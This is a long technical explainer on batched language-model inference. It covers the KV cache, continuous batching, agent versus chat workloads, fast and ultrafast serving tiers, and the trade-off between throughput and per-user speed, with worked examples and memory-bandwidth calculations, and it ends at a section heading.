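# Batched inference: throughput, latency and the value of very fast token generation

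## How one machine serves many conversations

Batched inference means running a trained language model for many users at the same time on the same hardware. Nearly every commercial chatbot, coding assistant and AI agent uses it because it is cheap. A processor that generates text for one person spends most of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and the same data could be used for other people's requests at little extra cost. However, each person's text is then generated more slowly. An operator can therefore use a machine to serve many people at a modest speed or a few at a high speed, and AI companies now sell both options. People disagree about how much the higher speed is worth, partly because conversations are full of pauses in which the model has nothing to do.

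### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise a 6,000-word contract, the contract and the question together come to roughly 8,000 tokens. The machine handles the request in two stages.

During prefill, the model processes the whole input before writing anything. The machine has all 8,000 tokens at the start, so it can process them in parallel, in large blocks of arithmetic that keep the processor busy. The model produces the first token of the summary at the end of prefill.

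Decode is the stage in which the model writes the rest, one token after another. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next token given all the text before it, so it cannot produce the tenth token before the ninth. The software picks one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 400-token summary takes about 400 runs. Some techniques guess a few tokens ahead and check the guesses in a single run, but a guess is kept only if every guess before it was right. Each run also has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, from memory, and with only one user, it does so to produce a single token.

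Decode would be even slower if the model had to reprocess the contract at every step. The KV cache avoids this. To compute the next token, each layer of the model compares the current position with every earlier token. For each earlier token, the layer uses a key to make the comparison and a value that holds the information to pass on. Both are lists of numbers that don't change as more text follows, so the machine computes them once and keeps them in the cache.

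The cache is bulky. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, worked out its size for Llama-2-70B, an older public model that they used as a stand-in for Microsoft's confidential ones. That model has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores eight keys and eight values per token. Every key or value consists of 128 numbers, at two bytes a number:

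80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

That is about a third of a megabyte for three quarters of a word, though other models store more or less per token. The contract alone would take up 2.6 gigabytes, and the cache grows with every token that the user or the model adds. Most of this work runs on GPUs, which normally keep the cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the large memory stacked beside the processor. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which must also hold the model's weights.

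### Sharing the machine

A batch is the set of requests that a machine advances together in one step, and each request occupies one slot in it. A benchmarking guide from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) compares this to a kitchen that sends one course to every table each round, because every active request gets one token per step.

On a hypothetical machine, a decode step for a single request takes 20 milliseconds, so one user receives 50 tokens per second, which is also the machine's total output. With four requests in the batch, the machine fetches the weights once for all four. The step grows only a little, say to 22 milliseconds, for the extra arithmetic and for reading four KV caches instead of one. Each user now receives about 45 tokens per second, and the machine produces about 182. Per-user speed, the output tokens per second that one user receives, has dropped by about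 a tenth, while throughput, the tokens produced per second over all users, has more than tripled. Real machines use far larger batches, where the loss of per-user speed is no longer so small.

The simplest way to run a batch is to collect four requests, start them together and take no more until all four have finished. But answers vary widely in length. If three of the four run to 100 tokens and the last to 1,000, three slots are empty for nine tenths of the time, and the batch uses under a third of its capacity. A request that arrives just as the short answers finish, a little over two seconds in, has to wait another 20 seconds for the long one, even though three slots are free.

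Continuous batching removes this waste. The scheduler updates the batch after every step, so a request leaves as soon as its last token is generated, and a waiting request takes its slot at the next step. Orca, a serving system that Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues presented in 2022, introduced the method for language models under the name iteration-level scheduling. It has since become standard practice. With continuous batching, a request occupies a slot only while the model is working on it, so a user who stops to think does not take one up.

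Users also notice a third quantity, the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. It covers any time in the queue plus prefill, so it grows with the length of the input. The duration of a whole request is then roughly

time to first token + output tokens ÷ per-user speed

Engineers often quote the inverse of per-user speed, the time per output token. For example, 20 milliseconds per token is 50 tokens per second.

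None of these numbers can substitute for another. In CNCF's published tests of a small model on one modest GPU, two server settings had almost the same average wait for the first token, 1.4 seconds. The second setting had about 50% more throughput, but its 95th-percentile time per output token was 494 milliseconds, a halting two tokens per second. The first setting's was about 50 milliseconds, fast enough for a smooth reply. The guide recommends measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within set limits on both kinds of delay.

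### Chat turns and agent turns

In a simple chat, a person sends a message, the model prefills it and decodes an answer, and the person reads it. An agent can run the model several times for one request. When a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the model will probably start by writing a short instruction to open a file. Ordinary software opens the file and adds its contents to the context, which is all the text the model takes into account. The model runs again on the longer context and writes an edit. The software applies the edit and runs the tests, which might take a minute, and then the model runs again on the results. This repeats until the model writes a final report for the user.

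A model call is one request to the model, with its own prefill and decode. A turn is one user request and everything the system does to answer it, which may take many model calls. A session is a series of turns that share one growing context. A gap is a period within a session when no model call is running, because a tool or a person is working.

Arya and colleagues measured how far chat and agent traffic differ on these counts, using records of more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 applications in mid-2026. Their clearest example of an agent is Deep Research, which searches a company's documents in a long loop before it answers. It averaged 9.38 model calls per turn, with a median of 13 per session. Enterprise Chat averaged 2.49 calls per turn, with a median of three per session. People sent about as many messages to one as to the other, 2.62 turns per session for Deep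 Research and 2.29 for Enterprise Chat, so the additional calls came from the agent's own loop. The difference is one of degree, because chat products also look things up and pass requests between models, and 60% of the chat calls began without a new message from a person.

Each call in an agent's session takes the accumulated context as input, so agents process far more tokens than they generate. Deep Research had 52 input tokens for each output token, counting text again each time a call included it. If the machine still holds the KV cache from the previous call, it only needs to prefill the new tokens. About 80% of Deep Research's input tokens came from the cache, compared with 27% for Enterprise Chat.

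The context also grows as the loop continues. The median Deep Research context was 9,764 tokens at the first call, 41,045 by the eleventh and 68,118 by the thirtieth. At the Llama-2-70B rate, a single session's cache would grow from 3.2 gigabytes to 22.3, more than a quarter of an H100's memory. But in 91% of the sessions with more than one call, the context shrank at least once, and the median cut left less than a quarter of it. Systems commonly summarise or drop old material when a context gets too long, which would produce this pattern, but the records don't include the cause of each cut.

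In Deep Research, the median gap was 7.5 seconds within a turn, while tools ran, and 125 seconds between turns, while the user read the answer and decided what to ask next. In Enterprise Chat, the medians were 4.6 and 146.5 seconds. During a gap, the session gives up its slot in the batch, but its KV cache stays in memory unless the operator discards it and runs prefill again later.

### How fast models write in late 2026

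At standard service, the leading models write tens of tokens per second. *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, from the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second and GPT-5.6 Sol at 68, both at their highest reasoning setting. Anthropic's models have similar speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62.2 for that model, released in September 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Fifty-four tokens per second is about 40 words per second, roughly ten times as fast as most people read. The speed is therefore a constraint mainly when nobody is reading along, such as when a model reasons at length before answering or an agent works through its loop.

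The next step up is a fast mode, which costs more per token. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 can generate output at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. The mode runs the same model in a different serving configuration and does not shorten the time to first token. OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide also lists a speedup of up to 2.5 times.

OpenAI does not guarantee the full "up to" 2.5 times speedup. That speedup would bring GPT-5.6 Sol from its measured speed to 170 tokens per second, but in *Fast mode for API Customers* OpenAI commits only to "99% > 80 tokens per second" for that model, and it makes no latency commitment for GPT-6 Astra. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many model providers, shows a median of 84 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode on its live traffic, with 1.1 seconds to the first token. That median is about 1.6 times the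 standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different workloads.

Service faster than the fast modes barely existed for the most capable models before the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens per second for a limited group of customers, running on chips from Cerebras, a company that builds processors for speed. OpenAI described this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a baseline of 54 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured the standard speed at 68 tokens per second, which makes the multiple 11. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, written for Cerebras, Er (2026) put Ultrafast at five times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in Fast mode, which implies that Fast mode ran at about 150 tokens per second.

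Ultrafast has since spread to newer models and other hardware. Harris (2026) reported for NVIDIA, in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, that by October OpenAI was offering it for GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at up to eight times the model's standard speed. If the standard speed is the measured 54 tokens per second, the maximum is about 430. OpenAI added the mode to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

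Other language models have reportedly exceeded 750 tokens per second. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (C# Corner, 2026) reported more than 1,000 in February for a smaller coding model, also on Cerebras hardware. In June the Chinese company Xiaomi announced 1,000 for a model with a trillion parameters, in a post shared on a programmers' forum (gainsurier, *MiMo-v2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026).

Users benefit more from such speeds when the model has more to write. CNCF used answers of about 4,000 tokens to represent reasoning work and about 128 tokens to represent a single call by an agent. If the first token takes one second at either speed, going from 54 to 750 tokens per second cuts the long answer from 75 seconds to a little over six, nearly the full advertised speedup. The agent's call drops from 3.4 seconds to 1.2, less than a threefold speedup, and most of the remaining time is the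 wait for the first token.

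## The argument over how much very fast generation is worth

Analysts and buyers disagree about how much such speedups are worth. Some want operators to favour concurrency, the number of sessions they serve at once, because they think cheap tokens matter more than fast ones and agents spend much of their time waiting anyway. Others think that once a model is capable enough, customers will value speed most. Several large suppliers sell both kinds of service and offer very fast generation as a premium tier for some of the work.

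### The case for serving more sessions

The argument for concurrency starts with the savings from batching. Reiner Pope, a co-founder of the chip company MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that costs can be a thousand times higher without batching. Pope was comparing a large batch with no batching, and no fast mode on sale costs close to a thousand times the standard price.

*Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Dylan Patel and Nishball, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in February 2024, made a commercial version of the argument. It examined Groq, a startup whose chips hold the entire model in SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor itself. Patel and Nishball were impressed by the speed, but they judged hardware by its performance per dollar of total ownership cost, counting the tokens for all the users it could serve at once. Groq needed 576 chips to run Mixtral, an open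 model that fits on one H100. When both systems were set up for throughput, NVIDIA's had about ten times the performance per dollar of components. Companies selling access to Mixtral needed batches of 64 or more to make a profit, and they saw no market for charging ten times as much for low latency.

The second premise is that sessions spend much of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers a day of traffic from three deployed agents, reports far more idle time than execution time.

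Agents also wait for the harness, the software that runs the loop around the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that faster token generation alone cannot remove agents' bottlenecks.

When the model generates tokens faster, a session spends a larger share of its time waiting for tools. The machine can still stay busy, because continuous batching gives the empty slot to another session. Critics of fast hardware sometimes say that a faster machine only waits more, but it idles only if the operator runs out of other sessions or has nowhere to keep the waiting sessions' KV caches until their tools finish.

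The third premise is that delay does no harm when nobody is watching. Ben Thompson develops it in Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), which separates "answer inference", where a person wants a reply, from "agentic inference", where a computer does a task, eventually on the orders of another computer. An agent on an overnight job can tolerate slow responses but needs room for its context and history, so Thompson would use cheaper, slower memory to get more capacity. He suspects that the speed of the CPUs that run the tools will matter more than the speed of the GPUs. He expects agentic inference to become by far the largest market because the number of people does not limit it.

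Thompson makes exceptions for voice and wearable devices, where token speed will matter because people notice every pause. It also matters for coding today, but he calls that a "temporary use case" because he expects programmers to stop supervising the work.

Doubleword, which sells delayed inference at a discount, tells agent developers that they are paying "a premium for latency you don't need". Its own price comparison suggests that the premium can be modest. For one class of open model, it listed $1.80 per million output tokens for its delayed service, against an industry average of $2.34 for immediate service. The same comparison showed much larger savings from switching away from Claude and GPT models.

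### The case for speed

Thompson's argument has a gap, because a job that nobody watches can still hold somebody up. If a run that would have taken all night finishes by ten in the evening, its owner can start another before bed. Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) makes this point about the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project can finish. AI companies now use their own coding models to build the next ones, so Cerebras argues that faster generation helps them finish the next model sooner, and helps other firms do the same with their products. It imagines two equally able teams building the same business software, one in six weeks and the other, with fast inference, in three. The faster team has weeks to learn from its users before the other has any.

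Long reasoning adds to the tokens a model must generate one after another. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* calls human reading speed an obsolete benchmark for this reason. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes, and extra machines can't write different parts of it at once.

A person waiting for a response may also lose concentration. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that the chance of breaking a programmer's flow rises by 10% with every second of waiting. They were writing for Cognition, the company behind the coding tools Windsurf and Devin, and set themselves a five-second limit that they admitted was arbitrary. If the estimate means a one-in-ten chance of losing focus each second, 59% of users would still be concentrating after five seconds and 12% after twenty. The post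 gives no data behind the estimate, so the general claim that longer waits break concentration is more credible than these figures.

SemiAnalysis has come round to this view. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, say the firm had "historically been an SRAM machine hater". They date the change to December 2025, when NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its team in a deal they value at $20 billion or more, and to the surge in demand for the coding agent Claude Code soon afterwards. Their colleagues' behaviour also persuaded them. By April 2026, fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 80% of the firm's AI spending, and many of its engineers refused to move to the more capable Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode.

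The firm mainly changed its mind about whether customers would pay for faster generation. Patel and Nishball had already predicted in 2024 that providers would offer low-latency services once agents became popular, and Xie and colleagues still think GPUs have a large advantage in total throughput.

Developers outside the firm disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small, fast coding model. Willison (2026) expected it to be a "ferociously useful partner" for hands-on sessions, because a programmer could stay in flow and try more ideas. Goedecke, in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, disliked it because it made more mistakes than the full model. Users spend more time handling an agent's mistakes than waiting for it, so he thought that six times the speed would not make up for 20% more mistakes. With services such as Ultrafast, users no longer have to accept a weaker model to get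 fast generation, but a person still has to check the output, which takes as long as before.

OpenAI's case for Ultrafast rests mostly on new uses. During an outage, engineers could have the model read logs and recent code changes and help prepare a fix while the system is still down. A shopping assistant could check stock and answer a question before the customer gives up. OpenAI also says that researchers who used to run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could now go through several rounds in a working day. These are early examples from a seller, without measured benefits. The gain for researchers also depends on the experiment. Faster generation could greatly shorten one that consists of searching and summarising, but it would not shorten a six-hour model training run.

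*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, starts from a demonstration in which a Llama model on Cerebras hardware finished a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern lists ways to reduce that time. A programming language designed for models could express a whole program in a few tokens, training could compress long reasoning into a few steps, and a manufacturer could wire one model's weights permanently into a chip. If all the methods were combined, Gwern would not be surprised by a time of 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster than the demonstration.

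Gwern is interested in what future AI might be like. Circuits switch far faster than neurons, so a machine with human intelligence could still think many times faster than a person, though people tend to imagine machines that are much more intelligent than humans. Gwern uses an idea from control theory, that speed, power and intelligence can partly replace one another. A crude robot hand can do surprising things if its controller corrects it every millisecond, and ten fast copies of a small model, with another to choose the best attempt, might match a model ten times larger.

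Speed is most valuable in direct competition. A trader who is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades, and a robot with a fast enough camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing the other player's hand first. Gwern doubts that anyone outside such contests would need complicated programs within milliseconds. The essay makes a stronger case that extreme speed is possible than that ordinary customers would buy it.

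### Speed as one tier of service

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, expects operators to sell tokens in grades, as happens with other commodities.

In a March keynote, recorded in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang called high throughput and low latency "enemies of each other". High throughput needs a lot of arithmetic, low latency needs a lot of memory bandwidth, and a chip has limited room for both. Huang's hypothetical price list started with a slow free tier and rose through $3, $6 and $45 to $150 per million tokens. A researcher using 50 million tokens a day at the top price would spend $7,500 a day, which Huang thought a research team would readily accept. The more expensive tiers also included larger models and longer contexts, so the prices don't measure the value of speed alone.

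Huang advised operators whose work is mostly high-throughput to buy only NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPU systems. He said operators with a lot of coding and other valuable engineering work might add Groq chips to about 25% of the data centre. By August the Groq chips were in full production, and NVIDIA was promoting the combination as a way to "eliminate the traditional tradeoff", a bolder claim than Huang's in March.

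Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, rapid changes to code and work with tight deadlines. It recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and batch jobs, which is close to Thompson's position on unattended work.

Few people in the other two camps would object to a mixed fleet. Thompson expects fast chips to keep a relatively small market, and Xie and colleagues compare the choice to running a bus or a Ferrari, with many options in between and no certainty about which earns the most. The camps disagree about the size of the fast tier, which depends partly on how much sooner work gets finished when tokens are generated faster.

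### A worked example

Suppose an agent alternates between a model call that generates 500 tokens and a tool that runs for 8 seconds, and that the first token of each call arrives immediately. At 50 tokens per second, close to the standard speed of the leading models, generation takes 10 seconds and the full cycle takes 18. At 750 tokens per second, the maximum that OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol, generation takes two thirds of a second and the cycle takes 8.7 seconds. Making generation 15 times as fast therefore makes the agent only 2.1 times as fast.

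If each call writes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, the cycle falls from 208 seconds to 21.3, a 9.8-fold gain.

| Tokens per call | Tokens per second | Writing time | Full cycle | Sessions needed to fill one slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10 s | 18 s | 1.8 |
| 500 | 750 | 0.7 s | 8.7 s | 13 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 s | 208 s | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 750 | 13.3 s | 21.3 s | 1.6 |

The last column is the full cycle divided by the writing time. With short calls at the slow speed, a session uses its slot for 10 seconds out of every 18, so the operator needs an average of 1.8 sessions to keep the slot busy. At the fast speed the operator needs 13. In general,

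sessions per slot = 1 + (gap × per-user speed ÷ tokens per call)

Real gaps vary in length, so an operator would need some spare sessions as well.

Filling the fast slot takes 13 sessions, compared with 1.8 for the slow slot, but the fast slot also produces 15 times as many tokens. To match its output, an operator would need 15 slow slots and 27 sessions to fill them. For the same total output, the fast machine therefore has fewer sessions open and fewer KV caches to store, so the higher session count is weaker support for the concurrency camp than it looks. The case against the fast machine has to rest on its hardware cost and memory capacity, because the waiting alone doesn't count against it.

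The limit on the agent's overall gain is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel computers. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes on a part of the work that becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

For the short calls, *p* is 10/18, or 0.56, and *s* is 15, so the overall speedup is 2.1. Even instant generation would raise it only to 2.25, because the tool would still take 8 seconds, so a chip faster than 750 tokens per second would add almost nothing. For the long calls, *p* is 0.96 and the maximum speedup is 26.

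The same formula applies to Cerebras' two software teams. A 2.5-fold speedup in generation would cut six weeks to three only if generation took up 83% of the original time. With a 15-fold speedup, 54% would be enough. Either share seems high, because the six weeks also include the time people spend making decisions, reviewing code and sleeping.

The example leaves out the wait for the first token. *tok/s Is the Most Deceptive Performance Metric in Agentic Scenarios* (2026) describes a developer who ran the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a workstation and on Cerebras' cloud service. The cloud service's advertised speed was nearly 15 times the speed measured on the workstation, but in real coding work it decoded 6.6 times as fast. Both took about a second to produce the first token. Including that wait reduced the advantage to 3.5 times, without counting time spent running tools. The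 comparison is rough because it includes only 28 cloud generations, which had shorter contexts than those on the workstation. The developer also found that a faster agent reaches its usage limit sooner. Each call resent the growing context, and the session hit the service's limit on tokens per minute after 13 calls in about 65 seconds.

### What the answer depends on

Amdahl's law gives the speedup as a ratio, but a buyer may care more about the hours saved. Going from 50 to 750 tokens per second saves about 19 milliseconds per token, or 5.2 hours per million output tokens, however long the tool takes. If the fast service hypothetically cost an extra $100 per million output tokens and nothing extra for input, each hour saved would cost about $19. That is cheap if a programmer would otherwise be waiting for the result, but a waste of money if nobody will look at it until morning.

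The length of the gap still matters when a cycle has to finish within a time limit. A cycle with an eight-second tool call will exceed Cognition's five-second limit however fast the model generates tokens. Pan and colleagues therefore worked on the tools as well as the model. They ran eight searches at a time instead of four, which cut the number of search rounds from six to four with no loss of performance.

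The number of tokens per call affects the result most in the worked example. Studies disagree on how agents divide their time between tools and the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took 54–73% of the running time, while *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71–98%. This leaves open what explains the difference and which result is closer to ordinary use.

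Gaps while a session waits for the user raise the separate question of whether the operator can move its cache to cheaper memory. Gwern suggests having the model use this time to plan for the user's most likely answers, so that a considered response is ready when the real answer arrives.

Buyers also have substitutes for speed, such as running more agents at once. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Sarah Chieng treated keeping ten agents busy as a workaround for slow generation. This helps only to the extent that the work can be split up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of agents gained almost nothing on highly serial tasks, and fell short of the limit set by Amdahl's law even on highly parallel ones.

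On the supply side, the price of speed depends on how steeply throughput falls as each user's speed rises, and on whether operators can keep fast chips fully used. Even modest time savings may justify a fast tier if operators can keep the chips fully used cheaply. Otherwise, the size of that tier will depend on how many customers keep paying the premium after the novelty wears off.

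## Why serving more users slows each one

To estimate how much throughput an operator gives up for speed, start with the data that the machine reads from memory. At every decode step it reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read each user's KV cache separately, because each cache holds a different conversation. If reading takes up nearly all of the step, then

step time = (weight bytes + batch size × KV bytes per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

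Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the machine can fetch per second. Per-user speed is 1 ÷ step time, and throughput is batch size ÷ step time. Adding a user doesn't change how many weight bytes the machine must read, but it adds another cache, and the whole batch waits while the machine reads it.

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, presents the formula as a lower limit on step time. *LoopKV* (2026) adds a fixed delay for work that takes equally long however many bytes the machine reads. With that term, the formula predicted peak throughput to within 3% for the compressed cache formats that the paper checked. The paper also compared two formats that each stored 180 KiB per token of context but required different amounts of reading. The model in these tests runs the same layers several times, so it can read stored data more than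 once. The format that required 240 KiB of reads per token of context at each step decoded 1.36 times as fast as the one that required 360 KiB.

### Short and long contexts on one server

Suppose a model has 70 GB of weights and runs on a server with 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives that figure as the theoretical total for eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each token of context takes up 327,680 bytes of KV cache, as in Llama-2-70B.

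A user with a 10,000-token context then has a cache of 3.3 GB. With one such user, the machine reads 73 GB per step, which takes 1.14 milliseconds, so the user gets about 870 tokens per second. With 64 such users, it reads 280 GB per step, which takes 4.4 milliseconds, so each user gets about 229 tokens per second. Going from one user to 64 therefore raises total throughput 17-fold and cuts each user's speed by a factor of 3.8.

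With 100,000-token contexts, each cache is 33 GB. Going from one user to 32 now raises throughput only 2.9-fold and makes each user's output 10.9 times slower.

| Context per user | Users | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 73 GB | 873 | 873 |
| 10,000 tokens | 64 | 280 GB | 229 | 14,600 |
| 10,000 tokens | 128 | 489 GB | 131 | 16,700 |
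| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 103 GB | 623 | 623 |
| 100,000 tokens | 32 | 1,119 GB | 57 | 1,830 |

A real server would be slower than this, because the calculation leaves out every delay except reading from memory. But it shows where batching stops saving much. With short contexts, going from 64 to 128 users makes each user's output 43% slower and lowers the cost per token by only an eighth. At that point, so many users already share the cost of reading the weights that most of the remaining cost comes from reading each user's own cache.

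Reiner Pope made the same point when Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI companies could sell a very slow mode at a very low price. Pope said it wouldn't help much, because every token still needs its own cache reads and arithmetic. This limits how much of a discount an operator can offer slower users through larger batches alone. The operator can still save money in other ways, such as running the work when machines would otherwise be idle.

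Tests on real machines also show diminishing returns. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment on NVIDIA's A800 GPUs in which increasing simultaneous requests sixfold, from 8 to 48, cut costs by a factor of 2.6. The formula gives a factor of 2.5 for the same change with the 10,000-token contexts above, but the close match is partly luck because the models and machines differ.

### Why long contexts weaken the case for batching

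Batching saves money only on the data that users share, which is the model's weights. For a single user, the weights make up 96% of the bytes read in each step with a 10,000-token context, and 68% with a 100,000-token context. As more users join the batch, their combined caches outgrow the weights at about 21 users with the shorter context, but at just over two with the longer one.

As the batch grows, throughput approaches a ceiling equal to memory bandwidth divided by KV bytes per user. The ceiling is about 19,500 tokens per second with the short contexts and 1,950 with the long ones, which are ten times as long.

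*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains this in terms of arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a processor does per byte it reads. Arithmetic intensity for the weights rises in proportion to the batch size, because the processor reads each weight once and uses it for every user. For the caches, it stays at about one operation per byte in a standard model with 16-bit numbers, whatever the batch size.

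Epoch AI calculated the cost of reading the cache for Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache takes up about 360 KB per token, so with a 100,000-token context the machine reads 36 GB of cache for every token it generates. At $2 an hour for an H100, those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. A larger batch does not reduce this cost, because the machine reads each user's cache separately. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up about 60 KB per token, so by the same calculation its reads cost about a sixth as much.

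The design of the cache can therefore matter more than the size of the batch. A chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* calculates throughput for Llama 2-13B, an older model with an unusually large cache, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. With 8,192-token contexts, throughput would rise from 201 tokens per second with one user to 964 with 240, though memory could hold the caches of only about 16 users. If the cache were a fifth of the size, total throughput for 240 users would be 4,529 tokens per second. Later Llama models made this change by having several attention heads, the parts of the model that retrieve information from the context, share one set of keys and values.

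Some newer models further reduce the slowdown from long contexts. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses linear attention in about three quarters of its attention layers. These layers compress the whole context into a fixed-size block of numbers. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the amount of data such a layer reads per step stays constant however long the context gets. The remaining layers keep an ordinary cache that grows with the context, so long contexts still slow the model down, but less than if every layer kept one.

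A long context can also slow down other users in the batch whose contexts are short. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test on NVIDIA's GB300 in which a step took 9.8 milliseconds longer for a batch of mixed context lengths than for the comparison batch. Attention accounted for 8.4 of those milliseconds, because the short requests had to wait for the longest ones. Software developers are working on sorting requests by length within a step to reduce this wait.

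The time a step takes is only roughly proportional to the bytes it reads. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) measured Google's Gemma 4 while it served three requests with 32,000-token contexts. Each step read about 62 GB of weights and 10.6 GB of cache. The caches made up 15% of the bytes, but attention took 21% of the 50.7-millisecond step. In separate tests on an H100, cutting the bytes read by attention by 10% reduced attention time by only about 2%. *LoopKV* found a closer link between bytes and time, so the difference probably comes from how efficiently each program's attention code uses the memory. Where that code is inefficient, a smaller cache helps mainly by making room for more users.

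### When arithmetic becomes the limit

So far the arithmetic has cost nothing, because the processor can calculate while it waits for data. But it has to do two operations per parameter for every user, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic grows with the batch while the weight reads stay the same. The critical batch size is the point at which the two take equally long:

critical batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

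An H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 TB/s from memory. With two bytes per parameter, its critical batch size is 295, compared with 240 for the TPU v5e. Pope puts it at around 300 for most GPUs and says it has stayed fairly stable from the A100 to the B100, because arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth have both risen a lot. Beyond the critical size, each extra user lengthens the step proportionally, so every user gets tokens more slowly and total throughput barely improves.

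On a single chip with very short contexts, adding users to a batch would not slow each one until the batch reached a threshold size. In Epoch AI's simplest case, which ignores the caches, a batch of 295 runs as fast as a batch of one. Below the threshold, the slowdown comes from the caches and, when a model is spread over several chips, from communication between the chips.

Most leading open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which changes the sum. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token. However, different users' tokens need different experts, so a batch can make the machine read most of the model anyway. If a model uses one in *s* of its experts for each token and the choices are random, a batch of *b* users needs on average

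share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

With *s* = 32, one user needs 3% of the expert weights, 32 users need 64% and 128 users need 98%. The first 32 users save little by sharing, because the machine reads about 20 times as much expert data to produce 32 times as many tokens. *XShare* (2026) reports similar growth, with 62% of experts in use at a batch size of 32 and 95% at 64. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) found that at moderate batch sizes, the time to run a mixture-of-experts layer rises roughly in line with the number of different experts in use.

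*Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) tested models that check several guessed tokens in one run, which, like serving more users, brings in extra experts. The runs slowed down less than expected from the additional weight bytes, and the gap was largest for a model with many small experts.

Once nearly all the experts are in use, extra users slow the others only slightly, and this holds up to a much larger batch than in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The critical batch size grows by the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope took a ratio of eight for DeepSeek and got 2,000 to 3,000 users. Pope's parameter counts for DeepSeek V3, 700 billion in total and 37 billion active, imply a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700. For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, the same rule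 gives nearly 10,000.

Agents' long contexts make batches of that size hard to reach. When Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on coding sessions, the median request had 88,000 input tokens. An eight-GPU B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of KV cache, or about 490 contexts of that length. An operator can hold more caches by spreading the model over more GPUs, but a single server runs out of memory long before arithmetic becomes the limit.

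Memory capacity also suggests a lowest sensible speed. The weights and caches in use must fit in memory, and the time needed to read all of memory once is its capacity divided by its bandwidth. For NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, Pope estimates 288 GB ÷ 20 TB/s, or about 15 milliseconds, and 20 milliseconds is typical of many earlier chips. An operator gains little from a longer step, because by then the machine has read everything it holds. At one token per step, 15 to 20 milliseconds gives each user 50 to 67 tokens per second, close to the 54 to 68 that Artificial Analysis measured for OpenAI's standard service. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI doesn't publish its batch settings and techniques that produce several tokens per step would change the calculation.

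Waiting to join a large batch adds little to these times. With continuous batching, a request starts at the next step if a slot is free, so the wait is at most 20 milliseconds by Pope's figures.

### Epoch AI's model and the delay between chips

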